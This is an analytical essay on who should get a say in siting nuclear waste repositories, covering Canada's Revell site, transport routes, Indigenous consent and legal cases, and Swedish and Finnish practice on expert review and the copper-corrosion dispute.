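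Atikokan was not counted as an affected community until it asked to be. In April 2026, its council passed a resolution declaring that the repository could affect the town, and in July the federal guidelines listed it among the places whose services the NWMO must study. Fort Frances Times' *Atikokan to be included in Nuclear Waste Management Organization impact studies* quotes the town's chief administrator as saying that the NWMO's tone changed almost immediately. At a council meeting in September, the mayor called the earlier omission insulting, and an NWMO representative apologised for what was perhaps a mistake. Fort Frances Times' *NWMO* reports that another councillor did not think anyone had slighted the town. Atikokan's inclusion in the studies came about 19 months after the NWMO chose the site and did not give the town a vote.

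### The roads from southern Ontario

Most of the fuel is at reactors in southern Ontario, more than 1,500 km from Revell by road. According to Link2Build's *NWMO reveals waste-transport options*, an earlier NWMO plan would have moved it in up to 620 truck shipments a year (one to two a day) or on about 60 trains a year. The environmental coalition Northwatch, in its *Comments on the Nuclear Waste Management Organization’s Initial Project Description* (2026), expects two to three trucks a day for fifty years or more. The plan's 620 shipments average 1.7 a day over a whole year, but about 2.5 if trucks run only on working days, which is within Northwatch's range. Fifty years at 620 shipments a year would total about 31,000 loads.

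Northwatch's members live along Highways 11 and 17, the two routes through northeastern Ontario. They object to the low doses of radiation that bystanders and other drivers would receive from routine waste shipments, and to the larger release that could follow if a crash broke a container. The routes pass through five of the region's six districts, none of which has a vote in the siting process.

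The NWMO first left this journey out of its project description. According to van Wyck's *Comment on the Initial Project Description for the NWMO Deep Geological Repository* (2026), the only part of transport it included was the access roads at the site. The NWMO's reasons were that the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission regulates transport separately and that the trucks would use existing roads. When people objected, the NWMO replied that transport would have no new effects on their health or environment, even in an accident, because the fuel would travel in a commission-certified container. Northwatch answered in *NW comments NWMO supplementary response to SOI* (2026) that the plans name three containers, one of which, at last report, had neither a design nor a certificate.

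The NWMO is probably right that the risk on any one trip is very small. Several countries have moved spent fuel for decades, and the NWMO has tested its containers against impact, puncture, fire and immersion. Two more trucks a day would hardly change the traffic on a trunk road. But "no new impacts" is too strong a claim while one of the containers has no certificate, and the cargo would be new to the people living beside the highway even though the highway already exists.

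The federal assessors partly overruled the NWMO. Their April draft included transport outside the site in the assessment. Van Wyck's *Comment on the Draft Integrated Tailored Impact Statement Guidelines* (2026) called this an important correction. According to nuclear-news' *Canada's Federal Government in Disarray Over Nuclear Waste Project Assessment* (2026), opponents welcomed the final version in July as a rejection of the NWMO's attempt to exclude long-distance transport.

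The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Summary of the Integrated Guidelines* (2026) requires the NWMO to assess the effects of transport only around the site and along Highway 17 between Dryden and Ignace. For the rest of the journey, the NWMO must supply an updated plan covering packaging, route selection, security and emergency response. Trucks coming along Highway 17 from southern Ontario would reach Revell from the east, so the assessment would cover only about the last 40 km of their trip, less than 3% of it. Most communities on the route will therefore be able to comment on a plan but will have no study of how it would affect them. Law (2026) reports in *Canada issues notice about nuclear waste repository as possible national interest project* that Northwatch's Brennain Lloyd worries a national-interest listing could remove even the plan, because the official notice does not mention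 transport.

### Downstream

Opponents of the repository also count downstream communities among those at risk. The Revell area is near the divide between the Wabigoon and Turtle river systems, and a leak could in principle travel along either to people who live far from both host communities. This worry has a local precedent. In the 1960s and 1970s, mercury from a paper mill in Dryden poisoned the Wabigoon and the people of Grassy Narrows First Nation downstream.

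The NWMO's answer is in effect its safety case. *Confidence in Safety Revell Site 2023 Update* (2023) includes water in the project's basic safety objective and relies on the rock and the engineered barriers to hold the waste while it decays. If that is correct, people downstream face almost no risk and have little claim to a vote. But the same argument applies equally to Ignace, 43 km away, and nobody proposes to take away Ignace's right to refuse because the engineers expect no leak. Ignace has that right partly because it came forward and would live with the building work, the jobs and the new residents. A downstream community that asks for the same right has to argue from radiation risk alone, the subject on which residents are least reassured even though experts offer the most reassurance.

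### The harbour at Skutskär

Sweden faced the transport problem on a smaller scale in Tierp. SKB's proposed site there was north of the main town. Fuel arriving by sea would have had to land at Skutskär, in the neighbouring municipality of Älvkarleby, so the repository involved two municipalities. When Tierp declined, SKB no longer needed the harbour.

The Swedish veto covers facilities that store or dispose of nuclear waste, not harbours, so Älvkarleby would probably have had no legal power to stop a repository in Tierp. It did have practical power, because SKB needed the harbour and had already treated the municipality as a participant with its own feasibility study. Towns along a Canadian highway lack this power because the NWMO can use the public road without their consent.

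Sweden's choice of Forsmark for its repository largely avoided the question of whether municipalities along the transport route count as affected. Forsmark and the national fuel store at Oskarshamn are both on the coast and have harbours, so ships can carry the fuel between them without crossing a third municipality.

### Kimba and the Barngarla

An Australian case shows most clearly how much the definition of the affected community can matter. The federal government wanted a site for a national facility to dispose of low-level waste and temporarily store waste that is more radioactive. It favoured Napandee, a farm near the small town of Kimba in South Australia, and said it would look for broad community support. In late 2019 the district council held a postal ballot of its residents and ratepayers, who voted in favour by 452 to 282, or about 62%.

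The Barngarla people hold native title, a right under Australian law based on their traditional connection to the land, over much of the surrounding region. Barngarla people who neither lived nor paid rates in the district had no vote. Before the ballot, their corporation argued in court that this exclusion was racially discriminatory. The Federal Court rejected the claim in 2019 and again on appeal in 2020, because the council had excluded people for not being local electors rather than for their race. The Barngarla then held their own ballot. Of 209 eligible members, 83 voted, all against.

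Adding those 83 votes to the council's count would have cut support from 62% to 55%. If all 209 had voted no, it would have fallen to 48%. The second figure assumes a much higher turnout than the Barngarla ballot had, and it treats a people with its own claim to the land as just extra voters. Still, within a plausible range, a majority in Kimba depended on who received a ballot paper.

In November 2021 the resources minister, Keith Pitt, formally declared Napandee the site. Justice Natalie Charlesworth of the Federal Court set the declaration aside in July 2023 for apprehended bias. Pitt had spoken and acted as though the site was settled before he decided, so a fair-minded observer might reasonably have thought that his mind was closed. The court did not rule that the Barngarla should have had a vote, although people often cite the case as a victory for the excluded voters. But excluding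 the Barngarla from the vote left the government with an organised opponent that had never agreed to anything and had good reason to examine every step for mistakes. The government did not appeal and abandoned the site.

### How wide the circle should be

The first argument for defining the affected community narrowly is that a single council can take responsibility for a deal. It can negotiate terms, sign an agreement and answer to its voters for both, which forty towns along a highway could not easily do. Each extra veto also makes agreement less likely. If every community had an 80% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, two would both agree 64% of the time, and ten would all agree only 11% of the time. The true odds would differ because communities influence one another and an implementer can improve its offer, but one firm refusal would still stop the project.

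The argument for defining the affected community broadly is that people who bear a risk should have a say in whether to take it. A narrow definition lets an implementer find one small place that will gain, pay it, and leave much of the burden with its neighbours. Dryden's and Melgund's complaints both fit this description well.

The principle is hard to apply, though. The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that we cannot know whom a decision will affect until we know what the decision is, so a strict version would include nearly everyone who might be affected. For nuclear waste, that would include people who live near the fuel now, such as the millions around the reactors east of Toronto, who might be glad to see it go north. In a single large vote, they could impose the repository on both Ignace and Wabigoon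 Lake. Widening the electorate can therefore leave the most exposed people with less protection, while giving more groups a veto protects them but may produce no site.

There is a case for giving vetoes only to the few communities closest to the project, and real but lesser rights to everyone else: money for their own experts, a study of how the project would affect them, and compensation for any losses it causes them. These lesser rights are most useful before the host communities decide, when the implementer still needs goodwill and can still change the plan. Canada has offered neighbouring communities some of these rights, but mostly after Ignace and Wabigoon Lake had said yes.

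## Indigenous consent in the Canadian decisions

Eagle Lake First Nation's reserve is farther from the Revell site than Ignace, Dryden or Melgund, but the nation has a stronger legal claim to be heard than any of them. It is a rights-holder, meaning its treaty or inherent rights cover the land. The towns are stakeholders, which means a fair process should respect their interests but they have no constitutional right to be consulted.

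### What a First Nation has that a town lacks

Canadian provinces create municipalities by law and can merge or abolish them. A municipality's right to refuse a repository is only as strong as the law or policy that grants it. Ignace could refuse because the NWMO had promised to build only where it found a willing host.

Section 35 of the Constitution Act, 1982 protects Aboriginal and treaty rights, such as First Nations' rights to hunt and fish across their traditional territories. In 2004 the Supreme Court of Canada held in *Haida Nation* that the government must consult an Indigenous people before doing anything that might harm such rights, even if they have not yet proved their claim in court. What the government must do, which can include changing its plans, depends on how strong the claim is and how serious the harm could be. But this duty does not require the government to obtain consent.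 If it has consulted properly and can justify the harm, it may go ahead over a First Nation's objection.

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, sets a higher standard. Under Article 29(2), states must take effective measures to ensure that nobody stores or disposes of hazardous materials on Indigenous peoples' lands or territories without their free, prior and informed consent. This means they must be able to decide without pressure, before the project is approved, and with the relevant facts. Article 32(2), which covers any project that affects Indigenous lands, is worded more weakly and requires states to consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent.

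Canada voted against the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007. In 2021 it passed an act of the same name, which commits the federal government to bringing its laws into line with the declaration.

Lawyers disagree about whether consent under the declaration amounts to a veto. The Federal Court's *Kebaowek First Nation v. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories* (2025) sets out authorities on both sides. James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, wrote in 2009 that consent is the objective of consultation and not a general veto. Article 46 also allows the declaration's rights to be limited, but only as strictly necessary to protect other people's rights or meet a democratic society's most compelling needs. On the other side, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held in 2007 that Suriname had to obtain the Saramaka people's consent to large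 projects with a major impact on their territory.

A First Nation consents as a people, including members who live off its reserve. Eagle Lake First Nation has about 675 members, 313 of whom live off its reserve, according to its *Notice of Application* (2024). A vote limited to local residents would leave out nearly half the nation, much as the Kimba ballot left out most Barngarla people.

### Saugeen Ojibway Nation

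Two First Nations on Lake Huron, the Chippewas of Nawash and Saugeen First Nation, act together as Saugeen Ojibway Nation. Their territory includes the Bruce nuclear plant. Ontario Power Generation, the provincial utility that owns the plant, planned a separate repository beneath the site for low- and intermediate-level waste. The municipality of Kincardine agreed to host it in 2004, and a federal review panel recommended approval in 2015. But the utility had promised in 2013 not to build without Saugeen Ojibway Nation's support. On 31 January 2020, the nation's members voted 1,058 to 170 against the repository, and the utility dropped it.

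The utility stopped because it had made a promise to a nation on whose territory it owned reactors and wanted to keep working, not because a court or statute forced it to. The vote showed that a First Nation's refusal could end a project that already had a willing municipality and a favourable safety review.

Saugeen's consent was also a condition of the NWMO's search for a spent fuel site. In its *Statement to Members* (2024), the Saugeen Ojibway Nation credits its own decades of campaigning for this. The 2020 vote cannot have prompted the NWMO's commitment, though the earlier campaign may well have contributed, because the NWMO had already adopted a policy in October 2019 of seeking the consent of "impacted Indigenous peoples" before developing a repository. "Seeking" consent is weaker than promising to obtain it, but at the two finalist sites the NWMO required the consent of the First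 Nations it recognised as hosts.

By November 2024, Ignace, South Bruce and Wabigoon Lake had agreed to the project. Saugeen was still considering it, and its leaders had said a vote was unlikely before the end of the year, the NWMO's own deadline for choosing a site. The NWMO chose Revell ten days after Wabigoon Lake agreed. It gave technical study and community engagement as its reasons, but the simplest explanation for the timing is that Revell was the only site where every host it recognised had agreed.

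Saugeen's leaders called the NWMO's choice of the other site a historic victory for their right to decide, but also complained that the NWMO had acted alone, behind closed doors and without regard for their process of governance. Both reactions make sense, because the NWMO didn't build on Saugeen's territory without consent, but it didn't wait for an answer either. When two sites compete against a deadline, a nation that takes its time can lose the project. Losing it did Saugeen little harm, since many of its members had opposed the previous repository proposal. A nation that wanted the project would have had reason to hurry, which would have made its consent less free.

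### Wabigoon Lake's yes

Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had been involved in the project for 12 years when it voted. It had studied the project under a Learn More Agreement, a contract under which the NWMO pays a community's costs of learning about the repository. On 18 November 2024, the nation announced that its members had decided to continue.

World Nuclear News' *Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation says yes to next phase of repository process* reports that the nation described its decision as a commitment to explore whether the project is feasible, through a rigorous regulatory process that upholds Anishinaabe laws and values. The nation said its vote did not approve the project. Chief Clayton Wetelainen spoke of a sacred duty to protect the land for generations to come. The chief and council expected the studies and permits to take perhaps a decade, and said the nation would lead "every step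 of the way".

Neither that report nor NWMO's *Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation confirms it is a willing host community* (2024) gives the number of votes or the turnout. According to nuclear-news, the terms of the hosting agreement are not public either, whereas Ignace's contract is. A First Nation does not owe outsiders an account of how its members voted, and the secrecy does not invalidate its consent, but it does limit what others can learn from the decision. Outsiders cannot tell whether the yes vote was closer to 51% or 90%, which would be very different evidence about how Indigenous communities respond to a long and well-funded siting process.

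Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation still controls its own review of the project, and the NWMO has promised to meet the conditions set by that review. This gives the nation more continuing influence than most host municipalities have. It could use the conditions to demand changes to the design, the monitoring or the protection of water. The federal government and the nuclear regulator make the other decisions. Whether the nation could still stop the project by finding it unacceptable depends on how the hosting agreement deals with a negative review, which only the parties know.

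### Eagle Lake's claim to the same land

On 20 December 2024, three weeks after the NWMO chose the site, Eagle Lake First Nation asked the Federal Court to review the decision. The First Nation argues that the site is in its territory too, so the NWMO should have recognised it as a host with the power to say no.

In a comment to the federal assessors, Eagle Lake First Nation (2026) accepted that the site is in Wabigoon Lake's territory but said that it is also in Eagle Lake's. Eagle Lake does not say that Wabigoon Lake had no right to decide. Its claim rests partly on the two nations' shared history. In 1873 one chief, Kah-kee-y-ash, signed Treaty 3 on behalf of the people who are now Eagle Lake and Wabigoon Lake, and asked for two reserves on Wabigoon Lake and one on Eagle Lake. The government began to list a separate chief for Eagle Lake only in 1932. According to Eagle Lake, the two nations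 never clearly divided their harvesting areas, and many families have members in both.

The NWMO and Eagle Lake met at least ten times between 2017 and 2024, and signed and renewed several Learn More Agreements. Eagle Lake says that it repeatedly asked for host status, and that the NWMO had refused since at least late 2019 without giving reasons or criteria. At their last meeting, in October 2024, the NWMO promised to follow up on the request. Eagle Lake says it heard nothing more until it learned that the NWMO had chosen the site.

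Eagle Lake alleges that the NWMO shut it out because some members had raised concerns and the NWMO assumed the nation would vote no. Eagle Lake has never held a referendum on the repository or taken a formal position. Its lawyers argue that consent means nothing if the developer can choose to ask only those likely to agree.

The argument is sound in principle, but the evidence about the NWMO's motive is mixed. The NWMO gave Saugeen a right to refuse even though Saugeen's members had rejected a repository by about six to one. An organization that wanted to avoid every likely opponent would not have given Saugeen that right. However, the NWMO could hardly have avoided Saugeen, which had just stopped a repository beneath the Bruce plant.

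Distance alone does not settle whether Eagle Lake should have been a host. Its lawyers put its reserve about 79 km from the site and call this only marginally farther than the other hosts, which understates the difference, since Wabigoon Lake is 21 km away. Their comparison with the southern site is stronger. There the NWMO treated both Saugeen nations as hosts, although the Nawash reserve was farther from that site than Eagle Lake is from Revell. The NWMO could reply that the two Saugeen nations already acted jointly, while Eagle Lake and Wabigoon Lake do not. If that was its reason, it should have said so. Eagle Lake's best complaint is that the NWMO published no criteria for choosing hosts, because this holds whatever the NWMO's motive was.

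Eagle Lake wants the court to cancel the site decision and order the NWMO or the government to make the First Nation a host. Failing that, it asks the court to order the NWMO to negotiate in good faith for its consent before making any decision about the site. To win either order, Eagle Lake must persuade the court that the NWMO has public-law duties even though it is not legally an agent of the Crown. Eagle Lake's lawyers point to a 2016 memorandum in which the government delegated to the NWMO parts of its duty to consult.

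The NWMO's public replies have been friendly but have mostly avoided the question of host status. After the filing, a spokesperson said it had "always been open to engaging with any First Nation interested in this project" (Fort Frances Times, *Eagle Lake First Nation challenges NWMO in court*). In its *Response to Correspondence Regarding the Deep Geological Repository Project* (March 2026), the NWMO called Eagle Lake a "potentially affected Indigenous group" and offered meetings and a part in its studies of wild rice, moose and groundwater. It added that Eagle Lake had not answered a July 2025 invitation to take part in the assessment. Eagle Lake has since commented on the project in detail but says it is doing so "under duress".

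The case is moving more slowly than the project. The Narwhal reported that the court had set no hearing date by mid-January 2026, more than a year after the filing. Wabigoon Lake has joined the case as a respondent, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Eagle Lake First Nation v. The Attorney General of Canada et al*, so two nations that signed the treaty as one are now on opposite sides. Eagle Lake asked for the federal assessment to wait for the ruling, but the assessment agency said that only the NWMO could pause the timeline. Eagle Lake's lawyer, Kate Kempton, worries that a judge will find it harder to cancel the site as more money is spent on it. A national-interest designation would add to the pressure on the judge.

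### The Kebaowek rulings

How much the UN declaration can help Eagle Lake depends on a separate dispute at Chalk River, a nuclear research site near the Ottawa River. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories wants to build a mound there for up to a million cubic metres of low-level waste. Kebaowek First Nation, an Algonquin nation whose traditional territory includes the site, objected. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission approved construction in January 2024, saying it had no power to decide how the declaration applied in Canadian law.

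In February 2025, Justice Julie Blackhawk of the Federal Court ruled that the commission was wrong not to use the declaration to interpret its duty to consult, as the 2021 Act required. She made clear that this did not give Kebaowek a veto. Fasken's *The Federal Court finds that FPIC is not a veto* (2025), a law firm's summary, quotes the court as saying that consent guarantees a "right to a robust process". Blackhawk ordered the commission's staff and the company to resume talks, adapt them to Kebaowek's laws and knowledge, and aim for an agreement by 30 September 2026.

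The talks did not reach an agreement. Kebaowek suspended them on 24 September, saying it had not received enough money to develop its own legal framework for consent. The commission denied this. On 16 October the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously overturned the 2025 ruling and restored the commission's approval. Justice Wyman Webb held that the 2021 Act does not put the declaration's articles into immediate effect (Mach, 2026, *UNDRIP does not automatically prevail when inconsistent with Canadian law*). The Act sets up a process for the government and Indigenous peoples to resolve conflicts between the declaration and Canadian law. Until they do, the commission can follow existing consultation law.

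The ruling leaves Article 29(2) with little direct force in Canada for now. Kebaowek's lawyer, Lara Koerner-Yeo, told Mach that the commission may still take the declaration into account but does not have to. The Supreme Court may change this. In October, Kebaowek had not decided whether to appeal, but the Supreme Court had already agreed to hear a case about British Columbia's similar law. The province's appeal court had interpreted that law as having immediate legal effect.

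The appeal ruling weakens only one of Eagle Lake's arguments. Eagle Lake says in its application that the 2021 Act brought the declaration's rights into Canadian law, and the Federal Court must now follow the appeal judges on that point. But Eagle Lake also relies on section 35 and on the NWMO's own promises, and neither depends on the declaration. Its section 35 argument may be stronger than Kebaowek's. Chalk River has held nuclear waste and been closed to the Algonquin since the 1940s, and Justice Blackhawk found that Kebaowek had not shown that the mound would cause any new harm to its rights. Revell holds no waste yet, and Eagle Lake says its members still use the land.

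Kebaowek has had more success with ordinary environmental law. In May 2026 the Court of Appeal sent the company's species-at-risk permit back to the environment minister, who had not properly explained why no other site would be better for a threatened turtle and two species of bat. The Equity's *Court rejects CNL's appeal of previous species-at-risk ruling* (2026) reports that Kebaowek and three environmental groups brought the case jointly. A nation without a right to refuse can still delay a project for years, so a developer does not necessarily save time by not asking for consent.

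### Whether every affected nation must consent

Days before the NWMO chose Revell, the Assembly of First Nations, which represents First Nations nationally through their chiefs, urged it to seek consent from many more communities. According to Warren Bernauer and Elysia Petrone in Policy Options, the assembly wanted the NWMO to obtain consent from all affected First Nations before any critical decision. These would include nations along the transport routes, nations in the same watershed, and others whose rights and responsibilities do not depend on being near the site.

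The proposal would deal with Eagle Lake's complaint, since the NWMO could no longer choose one of two nations with claims to the same land. It also fits with the fact that Indigenous territories overlap and that a nation's duties to a river may extend far beyond its reserve.

If more nations had to consent, any one of them could block the repository, which is in part what consent means. Wabigoon Lake could have blocked Revell by itself, and the NWMO accepted that risk because it had another site. If Eagle Lake also had to agree, the NWMO would have been more likely to lose Revell, but it could still have looked elsewhere. A refusal on the transport route would have a wider effect, because fuel from southern Ontario would have to cross many of the same territories to reach almost any northern site. A single refusal could therefore rule out most of the north.

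A refusal also affects other First Nations. Saugeen's territory already holds 45% of Canada's used fuel. Its leaders call continued storage there unacceptable and have asked what will happen if nobody builds the northern repository. A nation along the highway that refused to let the trucks through would in effect be deciding to keep the fuel on Lake Huron. Chalk River has a similar conflict. Another Algonquin nation, the Algonquins of Pikwàkanagàn First Nation, consented to the mound because it expected the facility to help protect its lands and waters, and in return for a role in monitoring the site, according to its *Near Surface Disposal Facility (NSDF) Judicial Review Appeal & Intervenor Hearings*. If every affected nation had to agree, Kebaowek's refusal would override that consent.

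The declaration's wording suggests a narrower rule. Article 29(2), the stronger provision, covers storing or disposing of hazardous material on a people's territory. Transport through a territory fits better under Article 32(2), which requires a real attempt to reach agreement. On this reading, every nation with a credible claim to the site would have to consent, while nations along the route would be entitled to serious negotiation but not a veto. Someone would still have to judge which claims are credible, and it should not be the NWMO, which has an interest in the outcome.

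Treaty 3 raises a harder problem because it is unclear which group should decide. The treaty, which 24 chiefs signed on behalf of about 4,000 people, covers much of northwestern Ontario. In 2011, elders issued a declaration opposing nuclear waste storage anywhere in the treaty area. Grand Council Treaty #3, the political organization of the treaty's First Nations, still supports that declaration and has passed resolutions expressing concern about the repository. If the treaty nations hold the territory together, Wabigoon Lake's consent was not enough on its own. But a regional veto would take away the self-determination that consent is meant to protect if each nation decides for its own lands. The NWMO took the second view, which is defensible but hard to reconcile with ignoring Eagle Lake's claim to the same land.

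## How residents judge safety: independent experts, regulators and critics

Town councils, First Nations and others with the power to consent to a repository have to decide whether to believe it will be safe, but few can check for themselves. SKB's main safety analysis for Forsmark runs to about 900 pages and draws on decades of research, and SKB has an interest in the result because it needs the community's consent. Olof Söderberg, the Swedish government's special adviser on nuclear waste, said in 2002 in Statens offentliga utredningar's *Plats för slutförvaring av kärnavfall* that democracies and scientists settle questions differently, and that it was unclear how a municipality should handle a question that was both political and scientific.

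Berggren and Persson (2014), two municipal officials who worked on the project in Östhammar and Oskarshamn, write in *Public Involvement and Participation in Site Selection for Spent Nuclear Waste* that residents' consent requires unbroken trust in the safety case but not a detailed understanding of it. They doubt that any single expert understands the whole safety case. In their experience, residents ask whether the system seems sound and whether they can trust the experts.

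In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman says a layperson choosing between experts can look at how well each answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree, what credentials and interests each has, and how often each has been right before. For a repository, no expert has a track record over 100,000 years. Agreement among many experts is also weaker evidence if they all rely on the implementer's data. Residents therefore depend heavily on hearing critics question the experts, and on a competent regulator with no stake in the answer. Berggren and Persson call this questioning "stretching", and want forums where critics can question both SKB and the regulator in public.

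### Grants from Sweden's Nuclear Waste Fund

Swedish nuclear companies pay a fee, based mostly on the electricity they produce, into a state-run fund. According to the Nuclear Waste Fund, the National Debt Office usually decides how to use the money, or, in some cases, the government does. Most of it goes to SKB and the reactor owners to deal with the waste, but municipalities can claim the cost of reviewing the plans and informing residents.

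The sums are small, as successive editions of the Swedish National Debt Office's *How is nuclear waste management to be financed* show.

| Payments from the fund, SEK million | 2018 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKB | 1,512.0 | 1,406.6 | 1,217.8 | 1,442.2 | 1,859.6 |
| Östhammar | 7.1 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Oskarshamn | 3.7 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

The table can't be used to compare reviewing budgets, because SKB's share covers far more than its safety case. Still, Östhammar's 7.1 million kronor in 2018 (roughly US$800,000) could not have paid for a second safety analysis.

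Östhammar spent much of its money on involving people. Politicians from every party on the council sat in two review groups, one for each law under which SKB had applied. A single group replaced both in 2019. A larger reference group included the whole council, neighbouring municipalities and local environmental groups. Östhammar and Oskarshamn both held public meetings and exhibitions and worked with schools. After SKB chose Forsmark in 2009, Östhammar enlarged its organisation, while Oskarshamn cut its own.

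Östhammar's councillors knew the project well, but they did not try to judge long-term safety themselves. The municipality relied on the Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) for that, according to the agenda paper for the council's 2020 vote (Östhammars kommun, *Kallelse och ärendelista*, 2020). The councillors focused on matters where local knowledge helped, such as lorry noise, and on who would be responsible for the repository after closure. Parliament clarified the state's responsibility in June 2020, four months before the vote.

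The fund has also paid for three national environmental groups to take part in the consultations. This is unusual, because the nuclear industry was in effect paying for criticism of its own project. The most active group was MKG, an office that several environmental organisations set up to scrutinise nuclear waste plans. It had its own experts and an expert board.

Miljödepartementet's *Långsiktig finansiering av kommuners och ideella föreningars medverkan i frågor om slutförvar* (2022), a memorandum from the environment ministry, describes the rules at the time for funding nonprofit groups. A group needed a democratically elected board and at least 1,000 members, though smaller groups could combine to qualify. Each group could receive up to 2.5 million kronor a year, and all groups together up to 3.5 million. They could spend the money on staff and offices, but not on information aimed directly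 at the public, except as part of the consultation. The fund also stopped paying for work done more than 12 months after the authorities gave public notice of the permit application, an odd cutoff because the hardest questions about Forsmark came later. The government instead proposed support from the state budget for 2018, according to SSM's *Informationsblad om statligt stöd för arbete med använt kärnbränsle* (2022). The ministry's memorandum proposed reopening the fund to groups and lowering the minimum to 100 members.

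Municipalities could claim for work on SKB's environmental application, but they also had trouble getting full funding to follow SSM's reviews, which continue for years after the council's vote. In 2019 both towns asked the government to cover every stage until closure. The ministry proposed letting them use the funding for more of these stages but did not propose increasing it. The Debt Office can also refuse particular items. Östhammars kommun's *Aktuellt i slutförvarsfrågan* (2026) reports that the office granted most of the town's application for 2026 but rejected a cultural initiative and a book project. The town has appealed to the government.

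### Contracts with the implementer in Canada

In Canada, the NWMO paid communities directly. South Bruce, the southern finalist, held workshops in the winter of 2019–20 and turned residents' concerns into 36 principles for judging the project. One principle was that the NWMO should pay for the municipality's experts. The Municipality of South Bruce's *Addressing the 36 Guiding Principles* (2024) explains that local taxpayers could not have afforded these experts.

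Under a multi-year funding agreement, the NWMO paid for consultants to peer-review studies of the project, including studies of radiological safety, wildlife, emergency services, traffic, roads and gravel supplies. The agreement also covered a housing strategy and investments in community wellbeing.

The industry ultimately pays in both countries, but in Sweden SKB does not decide whether its reviewers are funded. South Bruce had to negotiate its reviewing budget with the NWMO, whose work was under review, while also negotiating the terms on which it might host the repository. The consultants may still have been honest, and they had professional reputations to protect. But residents who already distrust the NWMO have reason to distrust a review it paid for. A council that would lose its staff and advisers by withdrawing also has a reason to stay in the siting process.

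Direct payment is more flexible. South Bruce could use its agreement for housing plans, while Östhammar had to appeal over a book. But the Swedish arrangement is better for judging safety, mainly because a state fund can also pay opponents whom neither the implementer nor the council would hire.

South Bruce also needed its consultants more than Östhammar did, because its residents voted before any regulator had reviewed a licence application. The municipality expected fuller answers to its safety questions from the federal assessment and licensing, but both would come after the NWMO had chosen a site.

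### When the regulator gives its answer

Berggren and Persson think people often underestimate the regulator's part in local consent. They want its experts to attend public meetings and want it to have the power to stop the project. Unlike a small town, a regulator can obtain the implementer's data, repeat the calculations and demand more work.

In Sweden, the nuclear regulator, SSM, and the Land and Environment Court both reported to the government on 23 January 2018, nearly seven years after the waste company, SKB, applied. Oskarshamn's council approved a plant for sealing the fuel into canisters that June, and Östhammar's council voted on the repository in October 2020, so both councils knew SSM's conclusion when they decided. Some environmental groups questioned SSM's independence, but the court found nothing to undermine confidence in the regulator's impartiality. After SKB starts digging,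 SSM must still approve further safety reports before a trial period and before routine operation.

Eurajoki's council agreed to host the repository in January 2000, when the Finnish regulator, STUK, had made only a preliminary appraisal. Nuclear Engineering International reports that STUK and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years on the project. Nearly all of that work came after the council's vote.

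The review of the operating licence by STUK, the regulator, ran more than two years past its original deadline. The ministry extended the deadline three times, according to World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review*, and STUK missed the last one by about a month. STUK's *Statement on the operating licence for a nuclear waste final disposal facility* (2025) attributes the delay partly to gaps and inconsistencies in Posiva's documents. Posiva was also still changing the disposal systems, and had to describe even the smallest changes in detail so that STUK could assess how they affected the case for long-term safety. STUK increased its supervision because it saw signs that schedule pressure might lead Posiva to move ahead before it had fully met the requirements.

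A delay this long gives residents useful evidence that STUK took its review seriously, because a regulator treating the review as a formality would have had little reason to hold up a national project. It does not prove that STUK's final answer was right. The delay had not yet happened when Eurajoki's council made its decision in 2000, so the council had to trust STUK to do its job properly over the next 25 years.

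### The dispute over copper

The Swedish and Finnish designs both rely on copper lasting a very long time underground. In theory, copper could react with water to form copper oxide and hydrogen:

2Cu + H₂O → Cu₂O + H₂

According to standard chemical data, this reaction raises free energy by about 91 kilojoules per mole, so it stops almost as soon as it starts. At 25 °C, it stops when the hydrogen reaches a pressure of about 10⁻¹⁶ atmospheres (e^(−91,000/RT), where R is the gas constant, 8.314, and T is 298 kelvin), which is too little to matter. SKB therefore expected the main long-term threat to be sulphide from the groundwater, which moves very slowly through the clay.

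In 1986 Gunnar Hultquist, a corrosion scientist at the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm, reported that copper in oxygen-free water released measurable amounts of hydrogen. Hultquist, Peter Szakálos and colleagues later sealed copper in water behind a palladium membrane, which lets hydrogen through, and measured hydrogen pressures far above the theoretical limit. They concluded that the copper was forming a product missing from the standard data and would keep corroding as long as the hydrogen could escape. A laboratory working for SSM also detected hydrogen. Researchers at Uppsala University, funded by SKB, then repeated the experiment with very pure materials and found no hydrogen they could attribute to corrosion, which shifted the dispute to where the hydrogen came from.

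The environmental groups helped to bring this argument before the court, which held five weeks of hearings in autumn 2017. The Land and Environment Court (2018) accepted the Forsmark site and had only minor doubts about the clay and rock. It was not satisfied about the canister. It found significant uncertainty about five matters:

- whether copper corrodes in oxygen-free water
- whether sulphide could eat small, deep pits into it
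- whether sulphide and mechanical stress together could crack it
- whether hydrogen could make it brittle
- whether radiation could make the pitting, cracking or brittleness worse

The worry about pits and cracks came partly from the "sauna effect", in which heat from the fuel might evaporate water near the canister and leave concentrated salts behind. The court concluded that the repository was permissible only if SKB could show it would be safe despite these uncertainties.

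SSM had recommended approval the same day. The court and SSM differed partly because SKB had given SSM detailed technical material that SKB left out of its environmental application. They also worked under different laws. The court could not consider research SKB planned for after the decision, while SSM could leave some questions for its later reviews. Both sides of the debate simplified the court's opinion. World Nuclear News' *Swedish municipality gives approval for fuel repository* describes it as positive, while an MKG headline called it a "no".

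SKB sent the government more evidence in April 2019, including new experiments and calculations. SKB now included one form of pitting that it had previously left out. On pessimistic assumptions, this made the risk rise faster at some point after tens of thousands of years, but did not significantly raise the maximum. SSM concluded in *Remiss av Svensk Kärnbränslehantering AB:s kompletterande yttrande i ärende om tillåtlighetsprövning* (2019) that SKB had answered the court's questions. SSM had asked two independent groups of experts to review SKB's work on corrosion, and one was considerably more critical than the other.

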